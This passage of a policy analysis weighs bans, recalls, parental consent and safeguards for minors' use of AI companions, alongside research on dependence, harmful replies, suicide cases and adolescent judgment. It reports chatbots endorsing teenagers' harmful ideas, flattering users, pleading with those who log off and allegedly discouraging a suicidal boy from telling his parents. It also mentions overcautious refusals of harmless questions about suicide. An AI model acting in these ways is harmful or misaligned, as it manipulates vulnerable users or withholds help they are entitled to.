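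A ban at 18 is also hard to reconcile with what else the law lets older teenagers do. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's ethics blog criticizes a British proposal to bar minors from simulated romance with chatbots. A 17-year-old could then legally have sex with another person but not role-play a romance with a chatbot. The comparison also counts against a consent rule, since a British 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to have sex.

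### Bernstein's proposal: treat a ban as a recall

Bernstein thinks "ban" is the wrong word for these proposals. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while most software needs no such proof. Regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. They therefore don't treat a companion sold for friendship as one, however much it affects the user's health. Bernstein would have regulators judge a product by its impact instead of its maker's intent.

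Under her framework, a company would need approval before launching a new companion. It would have to show that the product stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Approval comes too late for companions already on the market, so she considers recall the most urgent tool.

A recall withdraws or repairs a product found to be unsafe. Most recalls are voluntary. A carmaker that finds a fault, for example, reports it to the regulator and fixes it, partly because the regulator could otherwise force it to act. No agency can force a recall of AI companions. Bernstein suggests giving this power to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, and requiring companies to report harms and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with a companion.

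Recalling software can be easier than recalling a car part. Carmakers already fix some defects with "over-the-air" recalls, which send new software to the vehicle without the owner doing anything. Suppose a companion begins pleading with teenagers who try to log off, and the company's reports show the problem. The company, on its own initiative or on the regulator's order, changes the software on its servers, for example by removing the pleading for everyone or closing the companion to minors. The regulator verifies the change, and the feature or product returns only after the company has made it safe.

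A recall wouldn't reach a model a teenager had downloaded and was running on his own computer. A sudden change could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Bernstein notes that adults have been very distressed when an update altered their companion's personality, and she concludes that regulators should act before more children become attached. That distress is also a reason to warn users and withdraw a companion gradually where the danger allows.

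Bernstein calls the ban a recall, and she means it to be temporary. She points out that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter from the FDA listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually get approval. But the FDA examines each drug and tells its maker what is wrong, while a law banning all companions for minors wouldn't identify a fault in any particular product. If the law defines a companion as software that simulates a human relationship, a company can comply only by no longer making a companion.

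Bernstein's third requirement, on human relationships, would be especially hard to meet, because showing that a companion does not harm children's social development could take years of studying children who use it. She would allow limited testing before a product returned to the market, and researchers would normally need parents' permission to enroll the children.

Recalls and parental consent serve different purposes. An airbag recall makes the family car safer, but parents still have to decide whether their 16-year-old may drive it to a party. Similarly, a state could let a regulator recall defective companions and also require a parent's consent for the ones that remain. Consent might also come sooner, since a recall system needs an agency with new legal powers, staff and safety standards.

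### ITIF's case for safeguards without an access rule

ITIF would leave the decision with families but would not require companies to get a parent's consent first. Its supporters have included Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them.

The central proposal in the August 2026 report by Ambrose is a "child flag". When setting up a phone or tablet, a parent could mark its user as a child. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices. The parent would set the flag once per device, and no adult would have to show identification to use a chatbot.

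Ambrose would add parental controls over time, privacy, content and how much a chatbot flatters the child. In her examples, a companion might reward a child by celebrating an A on a test, or it might become "sad" or "emotionally distant" when the child fails to log in every day. She would rather let parents control such features than have the law prohibit them. But few parents would want a companion that acts sad when their child skips a day, and banning that feature for minors seems simpler than giving parents another setting to find.

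She does support imposing some duties directly on companies. She wants chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and disclose paid content. A chatbot offering a licensed professional's services should meet standards comparable to those for human professionals, and companions in roles such as teacher or therapist should have obligations to report abuse similar to those of humans in these roles. She also wants Congress to fund research on how companions affect children.

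She argues against age verification partly because a service can only find the minors by checking everybody, including adults who have no government ID or don't want to give up their anonymity. She also worries about giving parents too much access to chat logs. Some young people ask chatbots about sexuality or health because they feel unsafe raising the subject at home, and some parents do not have their child's best interests in mind.

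ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) warns that a ban would deprive young people of "the 24/7 support that safe AI companions can provide". That argument depends largely on the companions being safe, and Common Sense Media's position is that the main platforms are not safe for minors. If it is right, children would lose much less from a ban than ITIF suggests, at least until safer products exist.

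Ambrose's defense of flattery is weaker. She argues against restricting it by citing an experiment, published in *Science*, in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them even when the advice was bad. For children, that preference looks more like a reason to restrict flattery, because a child who enjoys bad advice is unlikely to complain or leave.

Like other parental controls, ITIF's plan depends on a parent acting. If nobody sets the flag, the child gets the same chatbot as an adult, apart from any protections the company provides anyway. Many parents will do nothing because they are busy or have never heard of AI companions. Their children may most need protection, although some of them may also most need someone to talk to.

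ITIF is less opposed to parental consent than its recommendations might suggest. Ambrose praises Meta for voluntarily barring teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, which she cites as an example of good self-regulation. She mainly objects to requiring consent by law and to the age checks that would follow.

### Chatbots as a bridge to tested help

In *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, Schleider and Morris (2026) note that adolescents already take their problems to general-purpose chatbots. They think the useful question is how to design chatbots for these conversations, since more than half of American children with mental health needs get no support. Jessica Schleider is a psychologist at Northwestern University and an unpaid adviser to Koko, which has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI to support users' mental health. Rob Morris is Koko's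 chief executive.

They want a chatbot to be a "bridge" to support that researchers have tested. If a girl typed that nothing will ever get better, the chatbot would offer her a short, structured exercise outside the chat, with the same content for every user, and help her reach human care if she needs it. It would not refuse to talk or start acting as her therapist. Psychologists call this kind of exercise a single-session intervention, and some take about ten minutes.

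The exercises have decent evidence behind them. In one randomized study, people who received an enhanced single-session exercise were more than twice as likely to use crisis resources as those who received a standard crisis-line message. In a large trial of adolescents with elevated symptoms of depression, two online exercises reduced symptoms at three months compared with a supportive control. But the trials Schleider and Morris describe tested the exercises, not whether a chatbot can detect distress and direct the user to one. A teenager in the middle of a conversation with an attentive chatbot might ignore the offer.

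Schleider and Morris disagree with Torney about what a chatbot should do when it cannot help. Torney thinks it should refuse to discuss mental health with teenagers, and he called the claim that refusing could hurt them "false and cynical". Schleider and Morris cite users who felt dismissed by a refusal, which may discourage them from seeking help again. Both sides distrust long, improvised therapy from a chatbot, so they disagree less than it first appears. A refusal that came with a tested exercise might satisfy some of Torney's concerns.

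Parental consent could make the bridge harder for teenagers to use. Schleider and Morris list parental involvement among the burdens of existing mental health apps, and adolescents value privacy when they look for help. A consent rule limited to companion apps would mostly avoid this problem, because the bridge is meant for general-purpose chatbots. If legislators extended the rule to ChatGPT, they could exempt crisis support so that teenagers wouldn't have to wait for a parent's permission to get help.

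### Four options compared

A rule that changes with age would fall between requiring consent up to 18 and not requiring it at all. Wartella suggested 12 or 13 as the limit. Children and Screens' *Experts Vote 7–2 to Support Parental Permission for Minors* mentions graduated access but doesn't specify the steps. One version could require consent below 13, put strong default safeguards on accounts for 13- to 15-year-olds, and let 16- and 17-year-olds loosen some of them.

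A minimum age of 13 would need better enforcement than it gets now. The most popular chatbots already set that minimum, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

The table shows who would decide under each option, who would have to act, and what must be true for the option to make sense.

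| Option | Who decides on access | Who bears the duty | Assumption about harm | Assumption about parents | Assumption about companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban to 18 | Legislators, for all minors | Companies must keep minors out | Current products are too dangerous for minors in general | They cannot make a product safe, and some will give in | They will not put safety first while they can compete for young users |
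| Consent to 18 | A parent | Companies must get consent; parents must judge and supervise | The danger is serious but depends partly on the child | They know their child and will take the request seriously | Their own safeguards are not enough, but they will carry out consent checks |
| Consent to 13, or graduated access | A parent at first, then increasingly the teenager | Companies must tell age groups apart and adjust protections | The danger falls, or judgment improves, with age | Younger children need their decision most | They can build suitable versions for different ages |
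| Safeguards only | The minor, unless a parent steps in | Companies must build protections; under ITIF's plan, parents must also turn some on | Most of it comes from features and situations that companies can fix | Enough of them will find and use the controls | They will build protections that work without excluding minors |

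## What is known of harm and benefit to minors

Each of the four options depends on an assumption about how dangerous AI companions are. There is some evidence for emotional dependence and for each harm on Weigle's list, but most of it comes from surveys, simulated conversations and individual cases. Very little of it can show that a companion made a minor worse off.

In September 2026, Nagata, Hur and colleagues reviewed the research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found links between generative AI and depression, anxiety, psychotic experiences, eating disorder risk and suicidality. But most of the studies were cross-sectional, measuring each person only once. Such a study can show that lonely teenagers use chatbots more, but it can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. The review covers generative AI in general, so many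 of its findings concern products like ChatGPT rather than AI companions.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for comfort so heavily that going without it causes distress or that the reliance crowds out other relationships. Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University (2026) analyzed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many had started using it for support or creative play. They described becoming strongly attached, feeling distressed when they stayed away, needing more and more time with the characters, and going back after trying to quit. Those are standard signs of a behavioral addiction. People who post about trouble quitting aren't typical users, so the study can't show how common such dependence is.

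The best evidence on what comes first is a longitudinal study, one that measures the same people repeatedly. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and used a cross-lagged model, which in simplified form consists of two equations:

later dependence = a₁ + b₁ × earlier dependence + c × earlier distress

later distress = a₂ + b₂ × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

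Nagata and colleagues report that adolescents' anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, even after accounting for their earlier dependence. Dependence did not clearly predict later anxiety and depression after accounting for earlier levels of both. Two motives, escaping from problems and looking for social connection, partly explained the link between anxiety and depression and later dependence.

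This result counts against the idea that AI dependence generally makes adolescents depressed or anxious. It is weaker evidence about today's companions, because the study was not limited to generative AI and came out before companions were so widely used. Because d measures an average effect, it could be near zero even if a few adolescents were seriously harmed, especially if others benefited. Harm that takes years to develop also might not appear between two surveys.

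Questionnaires on AI dependence can also measure something other than attachment to a companion. Nagata and colleagues reproduce an 11-item scale in which one item is about having trouble finishing work without generative AI. A student who relies on ChatGPT for every essay could score fairly high without feeling attached to it.

Some adolescents may become dependent on AI because they are unhappy at home. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a cross-sectional study, found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Anxiety accounted for a small part of the link between abuse and dependence. A child whose family is cruel or dismissive might well prefer a chatbot that is always patient, but this explanation is a guess because the researchers did not measure loneliness or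 ask why the adolescents used AI for support.

### Warm replies and expectations of relationships

A companion that never gets tired or offended could give a child unrealistic expectations of friends, but nobody seems to have followed children long enough to find out whether it does. Researchers have tested an earlier step, whether a chatbot's style makes children see it as human and feel close to it.

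Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, through an online research platform. Everyone read two short transcripts, in random order, in which a chatbot responds to a student whose classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot says that it cares, that it is proud of the student and that it will always be there to listen. The "transparent" chatbot is polite, mentions that AI has no feelings, and talks about what students in general experience. The children then rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

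| Children's average rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The differences in closeness, human-likeness and trust were statistically significant, but the difference in helpfulness was not (p = 0.082). Kim and colleagues concluded that the children found both styles similarly helpful.

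That conclusion is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31). The ratings for helpfulness had standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.14. Even in the least favorable case, a simple comparison of the same children's two ratings gives

t = 0.41 / ((1.04 + 1.14) / √284) ≈ 3.2

and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as significant. The published result probably depends on how the statistical model adjusted for the children's characteristics. If the two styles really were equally helpful, companies could make chatbots less warm at no cost to children. The raw ratings suggest a small cost.

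Among the 253 children who picked one style or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and 19% liked both. Parents were more cautious, but 53% also preferred the relational style. The paper is inconsistent about whether the parents were choosing for their child or for themselves. If they were choosing for their child, many would approve of the style that worries researchers.

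The children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Kim and colleagues call them socially and emotionally vulnerable, which seems too strong. Their mean anxiety score was 51.3, close to the average of 50 on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The children who preferred the transparent chatbot were calmer than most, with a mean of 44.9, but there were only about 35 of them.

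A bigger limitation of the experiment is that the children read conversations of about 175 words between a chatbot and an invented student, rather than chatting with one themselves. The student's messages also differ a little between the transcripts (in the relational one the student thanks the chatbot), so style was not the only difference. The study is decent evidence that warm wording makes a chatbot seem closer and more human to children, but it can't show that months of warm wording make them dependent or lead them to expect the same from friends.

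The experiment in *Science* mentioned earlier, which Nagata and colleagues cite, is more relevant to the worry about relationships. Besides finding that people prefer flattering chatbots, it found that after a single conversation with one about a conflict with another person, participants were surer of their own position and less willing to take responsibility. If the same happened to a 14-year-old after every quarrel with a friend, the friendships could suffer. But the participants were adults, and the researchers did not follow their relationships over time.

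### Sleep and time with other people

The evidence on sleep is especially thin. Some teenagers in the Drexel study described losing sleep, and Nagata and colleagues list sleep problems among the things associated with problematic AI use. The review describes no experiment in which minors slept better after giving up a companion. Sleep loss is fairly easy to study because a phone can record when its owner is typing, and Nagata and colleagues recommend collecting such data at bedtime.

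The time teenagers lose with other people is harder to judge, because it depends on what they would otherwise be doing. An hour with an AI companion is a loss if it replaces time with a friend, but may not be if it replaces watching videos alone. The main trials involved adults.

Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These differences had modest and mixed effects. For example, talking about personal matters slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, compared with open-ended conversation. Most attention went to the finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end, and socialized less. But participants decided how much to use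 it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have chatted longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not test whether having one is better or worse than having none.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned first-year university students to text daily for two weeks with a supportive chatbot, text with another student chosen at random, or write a short journal entry. Texting with another student reduced loneliness. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though it didn't make the students lonelier either. Most of the students were only a little older than the minors a consent rule would cover, but starting university is an unusual time when nearly everyone is looking for friends.

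A Stanford team surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users. Those with fewer social ties were more likely to use it for companionship, and those who did tended to report lower well-being, particularly if they were heavy users. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether unhappy people turned to companions, as unhappy adolescents turned to AI in the Chinese longitudinal study, or whether companions made people unhappy.

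### What minors report: sexual content and harmful messages

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 harmful or unsafe experiences with a chatbot. Nagata and colleagues add that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

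The second figure may measure exposure rather than encouragement. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reprints the study's abstract, which says that 14.7% and 13.0% were "exposed to self-harm and suicidal messages, respectively". In a role-play, a character might talk about hurting himself without encouraging the user to do the same. Florida Atlantic's press release also uses the word "encouraged", so the stronger reading could be correct, depending on the exact question the teenagers answered.

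It is also unclear whom the percentages describe. Florida Atlantic University says in one place that nearly half of *users* had a harmful experience and in another that 47.1% of the *teenagers surveyed* did. In *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, a guide for parents, Gallagher (2026) treats the figure as a share of users. About 60% of the sample had used a chatbot, so 47.1% of users would be about 28% of the teenagers surveyed, while 47.1% of the teenagers surveyed would be about 78% of users.

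The 13 experiences vary widely in seriousness. About 32% said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, 23% felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% received false information. Anyone who has used a chatbot for long has probably received false information. The 47.1% is therefore a poor measure of serious harm, and the separate figures are more useful.

Some other results are surprising. Of the teenagers who had used chatbots, 60% said they did so for friendship, compared with 9% in Ofcom's British survey who used them for company or someone to talk to. Boys, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds reported more harm than others. Hinduja and Patchin found the result for sexual orientation counterintuitive, since earlier research found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risk online. One possible explanation is joke answers, a known problem in anonymous surveys of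 teenagers. If 5% of respondents had ticked every box for fun, they would account for about a third of the 14.7%. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but surveys are least reliable on rare and shocking events like these.

An Australian survey found lower rates. Researchers at the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, questioned 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of those who had used an AI assistant or companion had experienced a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common type, a rather vague category, was a chatbot "attempting to control them in some way" (13%). Nine percent had seen hateful remarks about a group of people, and 6% had received harmful advice.

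Five percent of the teenage users said a chatbot had shown them sexual images or engaged in sexual chat, and 4% of all the young users said one had shared real or AI-generated nude images or videos with them. Maheux and colleagues (2026) instead recorded what young Americans typed into generative AI, so they did not have to rely on users' memory or honesty. They found themes of sexuality, romance and violence, especially among the younger users.

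The Australian figures could be too low. The researchers recruited the children through their parents, and a 13-year-old may not want to admit to sexual chat in a survey that a parent handed over. The figures also provide little evidence about companions in particular, because only 8% of the children (about 156) had ever used one, while 70% had used ChatGPT.

Uncertainty about long-term effects matters less for sexual content than for dependence. Most parents don't want a chatbot to send their 11-year-old pornography, and they don't need evidence of long-term harm to justify that. Surveys and recorded typing both suggest that chatbots do this.

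### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers have also posed as teenagers in trouble and recorded chatbots' replies. This method can't measure how often real children receive dangerous advice, but it avoids unreliable survey answers because anyone can read the transcripts.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) presented popular chatbots with simulated crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Fewer than half of the replies were clinically appropriate, according to *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial by Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026). The chatbots recognized in 60% of cases that the teenager needed more help, and gave a referral to a specific crisis service in 36%.

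About 22% of companions' replies were appropriate, compared with 83% of general-purpose chatbots' replies. This is probably the strongest evidence for treating companions as a separate category, because both were tested on the same scenarios. The comparison doesn't explain why companions did worse. Their makers may have designed them to stay in character and please the user, or small companies may have spent less on safety.

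Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, tested whether chatbots would oppose a teenager's bad idea. In Clark's *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), he played troubled teenagers with ten chatbots that offered therapy or emotional support. Each proposed something harmful, and Clark counted how many chatbots endorsed it:

| The teenager's idea | Chatbots endorsing it, out of 10 |
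|---|---|
| Stay in her room for a month | 9 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 |
| Join AI friends in eternity | 3 |
| Date an older teacher | 3 |
| Bring a knife to school | 1 |
| Use cocaine | 0 |

Clark gives the total as 19 out of 60, or 32%, though the rows add up to 20. The chatbots firmly opposed obviously dangerous ideas, such as using cocaine, but nearly all supported a depressed girl's wish to withdraw from everyone for a month. Three endorsed joining AI friends in eternity, though Clark was not sure they had recognized the reference to suicide.

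*Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025) similarly found that most therapy-style chatbots avoided explicitly harmful statements, but that they handled severe mental health problems poorly. One character tested, Character.AI's Psychologist, had taken part in 176 million conversations.

In an August 2026 review for Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues found that newer models respond significantly better when a simulated teenager states directly that she wants to die (*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*). But the tests they reviewed support Torney's two complaints about safeguards. Chatbots still do worse when the signs are indirect or spread over several messages, and one study found more unsafe replies as a conversation went on. In a study of adults' indirect messages, the chatbots responded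 inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

Safety measures can also be too strict. Some chatbots refuse to answer harmless questions about suicide, such as what the word means. Referring users to a crisis line may not be enough. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling the crisis line the chatbot recommended, and some found the referral itself distressing.

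Adults wrote the messages used in these tests, usually one per conversation, and nobody has checked how closely they resemble what distressed teenagers write. Companies also update their products often, so results from 2025 may describe a chatbot that no longer exists. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 suggests that dangerous replies were still a problem, though OpenAI disputed the method. The tests show that some products have given dangerous replies to messages a child could plausibly send, but it is unknown how often real children have received such replies and acted on them.

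### Lawsuits and reported suicides

Parents have told Congress and the courts that chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) reports Senate testimony that two teenagers died by suicide after long interactions with chatbots that encouraged their plans.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become dependent on a character that had sexual and romantic conversations with him and failed to get him help. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

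The second case in the Senate testimony concerns Adam Raine, who was 16. His family alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT led to his death, according to Science News Explores' *5 things to remember when talking to a chatbot*. Zuromski and colleagues report that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A consent rule limited to dedicated companion apps would not have applied to his use of ChatGPT.

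Some cases like these would occur even if chatbots had no effect. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide. Since 64% of teenagers use chatbots, about 13% (0.64 × 0.204) would both use chatbots and have considered attempting suicide, even if the two were unrelated. Some of these teenagers would die by suicide and leave chat records.

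The transcripts can provide stronger evidence than coincidence alone. If a chatbot discouraged a suicidal boy from talking to his parents, it removed a chance for someone to help him, which is a serious failure whether or not he would otherwise have survived. Such a case can show that a feature is dangerous and give a company reason to change it long before anyone can estimate how many deaths the feature causes.

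News reports are a biased source for general conclusions about harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases and studies, includes an analysis by Chung and colleagues (2026) of 36 cases from the media. The cases involved psychosis, emotional dependence, hospitalization and suicide, with severe outcomes disproportionately among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but journalists may also be more likely to report the death of a 14-year-old than the psychiatric hospitalization of a 45-year-old.

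The same caution applies to "AI psychosis". In a survey of 1,003 young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid belief could plausibly make it worse, but people who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more because they can't sleep or have quarreled with the people around them. Nagata and colleagues think AI may shape or amplify psychotic experiences in vulnerable people rather than cause them directly.

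A randomized trial is unlikely ever to settle the question about suicide. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 teenagers would die by suicide in a year without a companion, and that having one doubled the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about

n = 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

teenagers in each group. No ethics committee would approve such a trial in any case. People who want to wait for proof that companions cause suicides are therefore asking for something that may never arrive, while people who treat the known cases as proof are overstating what anyone knows. More realistic evidence could come from trials with commoner outcomes, such as sleep or suicidal thoughts, and from companies' own records.

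### Evidence of benefit

In the Australian survey, 85% of young users said a chatbot had at some point made them feel happy, excited, smart, reassured or otherwise positive, while 47% said one had made them feel worried, angry, hopeless or otherwise negative. The question covered any feeling at any time, so a good answer to a homework problem could count as a benefit.

Of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion, 22% had talked to it about their feelings or problems, and 20% had asked it for advice about their mental health. Children with disabilities and sexually diverse teenagers were more likely than others to do both. Sexually diverse teenagers, who may have the most to gain from using AI, were also more likely to have harmful interactions.

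One fear is that AI will replace better sources of help. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, describes an English study in which nearly 3% of adolescents had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Use was much higher among marginalized and vulnerable young people, but chatbots seemed to add to other kinds of help rather than replace them. This is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show that the chatbots helped, and the few who relied on nothing else are the main concern.

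The strongest evidence of benefit comes from therapeutic chatbots rather than companions. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found good evidence that therapeutic chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term in some settings. Companions such as Replika may well do people good too, but trials of therapeutic chatbots don't prove it, because developers design those chatbots to deliver structured exercises, often with clinicians' involvement. Li, Geng and colleagues considered the evidence that companions reduce loneliness over a longer period to be only emerging.

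Companions might also let minors practice difficult conversations. A shy 15-year-old could rehearse asking someone to a dance, or an argument she needs to have with her coach. This is reasonable, since people learn many skills by rehearsing, but a companion may be too agreeable to prepare her for someone who says no. Children and Screens reports that robots may help children with autism communicate and interact socially, but may also reinforce their avoidance of difficult social situations. Those interventions use physical robots in organized programs, so they are only indirect evidence about companion apps.

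Play may be the most underrated benefit. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied how young people use Character.AI "for fun, feels, and finding themselves" and grouped the uses under restoration, exploration and transformation. Many of the teenagers in the Drexel study had also begun with creative play. Writing stories with a fictional character is a worthwhile hobby even if it doesn't improve anyone's mental health. These accounts explain why teenagers value companions, but they can't show whether users end up better off than they would have been with books, games or friends.

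People who dismiss teenagers' reports of feeling supported by AI companions often accept the same teenagers' reports of feeling manipulated, and defenders of companions do the reverse. Both kinds of report come from the same questionnaires and have the same weaknesses. The stakes differ, however, because the usual benefit is mild comfort for many users and the worst harm is death for a very few.

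### How far this supports restricting companions

There is a strong case for some protection, because companions have responded badly to simulated teenagers in crisis and some minors report sexual content and harmful advice. Unhappy adolescents also seem more likely to become dependent on companions. The evidence that companions harm the average minor is weak, since the longitudinal study found no such effect and trials in adults have had mixed results.

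Parental consent makes most sense where the danger varies from child to child, and the evidence suggests that it partly does. But the children in Kim and colleagues' study who preferred the warmer chatbot had somewhat worse relationships with their families, and adolescents who had been emotionally abused were more dependent on AI. Some of the minors who most need protection may want a companion partly because of the parent whose consent the law would require.

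## At what age young people can judge the risk

The age at which a parental consent rule ends matters most to minors who can't safely ask a parent. Baron would end it at 18 and Wartella at 12 or 13, so the useful evidence is about the ages in between.

### Reasoning and self-control

Psychologists call a decision "cold" when people make it calmly, with time to think, as when choosing next year's school courses. They call it "hot" when people make it while upset, excited or under pressure from friends.

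*Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, reached adult levels at about 16. Psychosocial maturity, the ability to show restraint when something is emotional, exciting or risky, reached adult levels only after 18. The paper therefore recommends an earlier legal age for decisions that depend mostly on reasoning and a later one for decisions that depend on restraint. The study was cross-sectional, so it did not follow anyone from adolescence into adulthood.

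Some kinds of self-control seem to mature late, even when people are calm. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The 17 tasks measured planning, working memory and the ability to suppress an automatic response, such as looking at a light that suddenly appears. Performance improved quickly from age 10 to 15 and slightly from 15 to 18. It leveled off between 18 and 20, when the fitted curves no longer showed a clear change with age.

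That is later than Icenogle's 16, but the two results are close. If most of the improvement is over by 15, a 16-year-old already performs almost as well as an adult. The exact age depends on the tasks and on how strictly researchers define "adult level".

Nagata and colleagues cite research in which adolescents took more risks when an on-screen avatar encouraged them and fewer when it discouraged them. An AI companion could plausibly influence them in the same way.

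### Consent to medical research

Doctors often need to know whether a child can make a serious decision. In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) discuss their study of 161 Dutch patients. According to *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, the patients were 6 to 18 years old and eligible for one of 13 real research projects, including 10 randomized trials. In a 15-to-20-minute interview, a clinician explained the project and tested whether the child could understand the information, reason about it, see how it applied to them and express a choice.

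Children aged 11.2 and older were generally competent to decide, and those aged 9.6 and younger were not. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot study of consent to genetic testing, found a similar upper cutoff of 11.8 years.

These results seem to favor Wartella, but Hein and colleagues recommend that both the child and a parent consent from age 12 until adulthood, partly because children still need their parents' guidance and limits. A minor who chooses to use a companion has already consented, so their recommendation would amount to the council's rule.

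The figure of 11.2 years is also hard to apply to companions because the patients had the project explained to them and had time to think and talk to their parents. Hein and colleagues suggest that children that age may be able to decide competently because they are given good information. A new user of a companion app gets a sign-up screen instead, and researchers don't yet know how likely the app is to harm her.

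Parents judged their own children competent more readily than the experts did. Hein and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors and researchers tended to call a child competent when they agreed with the child's decision. A parent deciding whether to allow an AI companion makes the same kind of informal assessment, and one who likes the idea may overestimate the child's judgment.

### Blakemore's evidence to Parliament

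On June 10, 2026, the psychologist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore of the University of Cambridge gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Neuroscience and digital childhoods*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, a member of the committee, said he had heard nothing to suggest that 16 was a better or worse minimum age for social media than 13. Blakemore replied that he was broadly right. She said neuroscience can describe how the brain develops but cannot "pinpoint a precise age at which someone is suddenly able to cope". She said the same of the ages of consent and criminal responsibility.

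Her main reason was that children of the same age differ so much. Kit Malthouse, who chaired the session, added that his 14-year-old daughter was probably much more mature than he had been at 17.

Blakemore did describe a pattern that fits the difference between hot and cold decisions. Brain regions that process emotion and reward develop fairly early and respond strongly during adolescence. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control, keeps developing into the 20s or early 30s. The end of brain development is not a workable age limit either, because legislators are unlikely to require parental consent for 30-year-olds.

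Any fixed age makes two kinds of mistake, as Hein and colleagues point out. It frees some minors who can't judge the risk and restricts some who can. Suppose that F is the share of minors of a certain age who can judge it, L is the cost of letting one who can't decide alone, and K is the cost of making one who can ask a parent. Consent is then worth requiring at that age if

(1 − F) × L > F × K

or, rearranged, if F is less than L / (L + K). If L is four times K, the requirement should end at the age when 80% of minors can judge the risk. If the two costs are equal, it should end at 50%. (This is a little generous to consent, because it assumes that parents decide well.)

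Baron and Wartella could therefore agree about what 14-year-olds can do and still choose different ages. Researchers could in principle measure F for companions, though none seem to have tried. K is partly a value judgment because it depends on how much a teenager's privacy and independence are worth.

### Signing up and stopping

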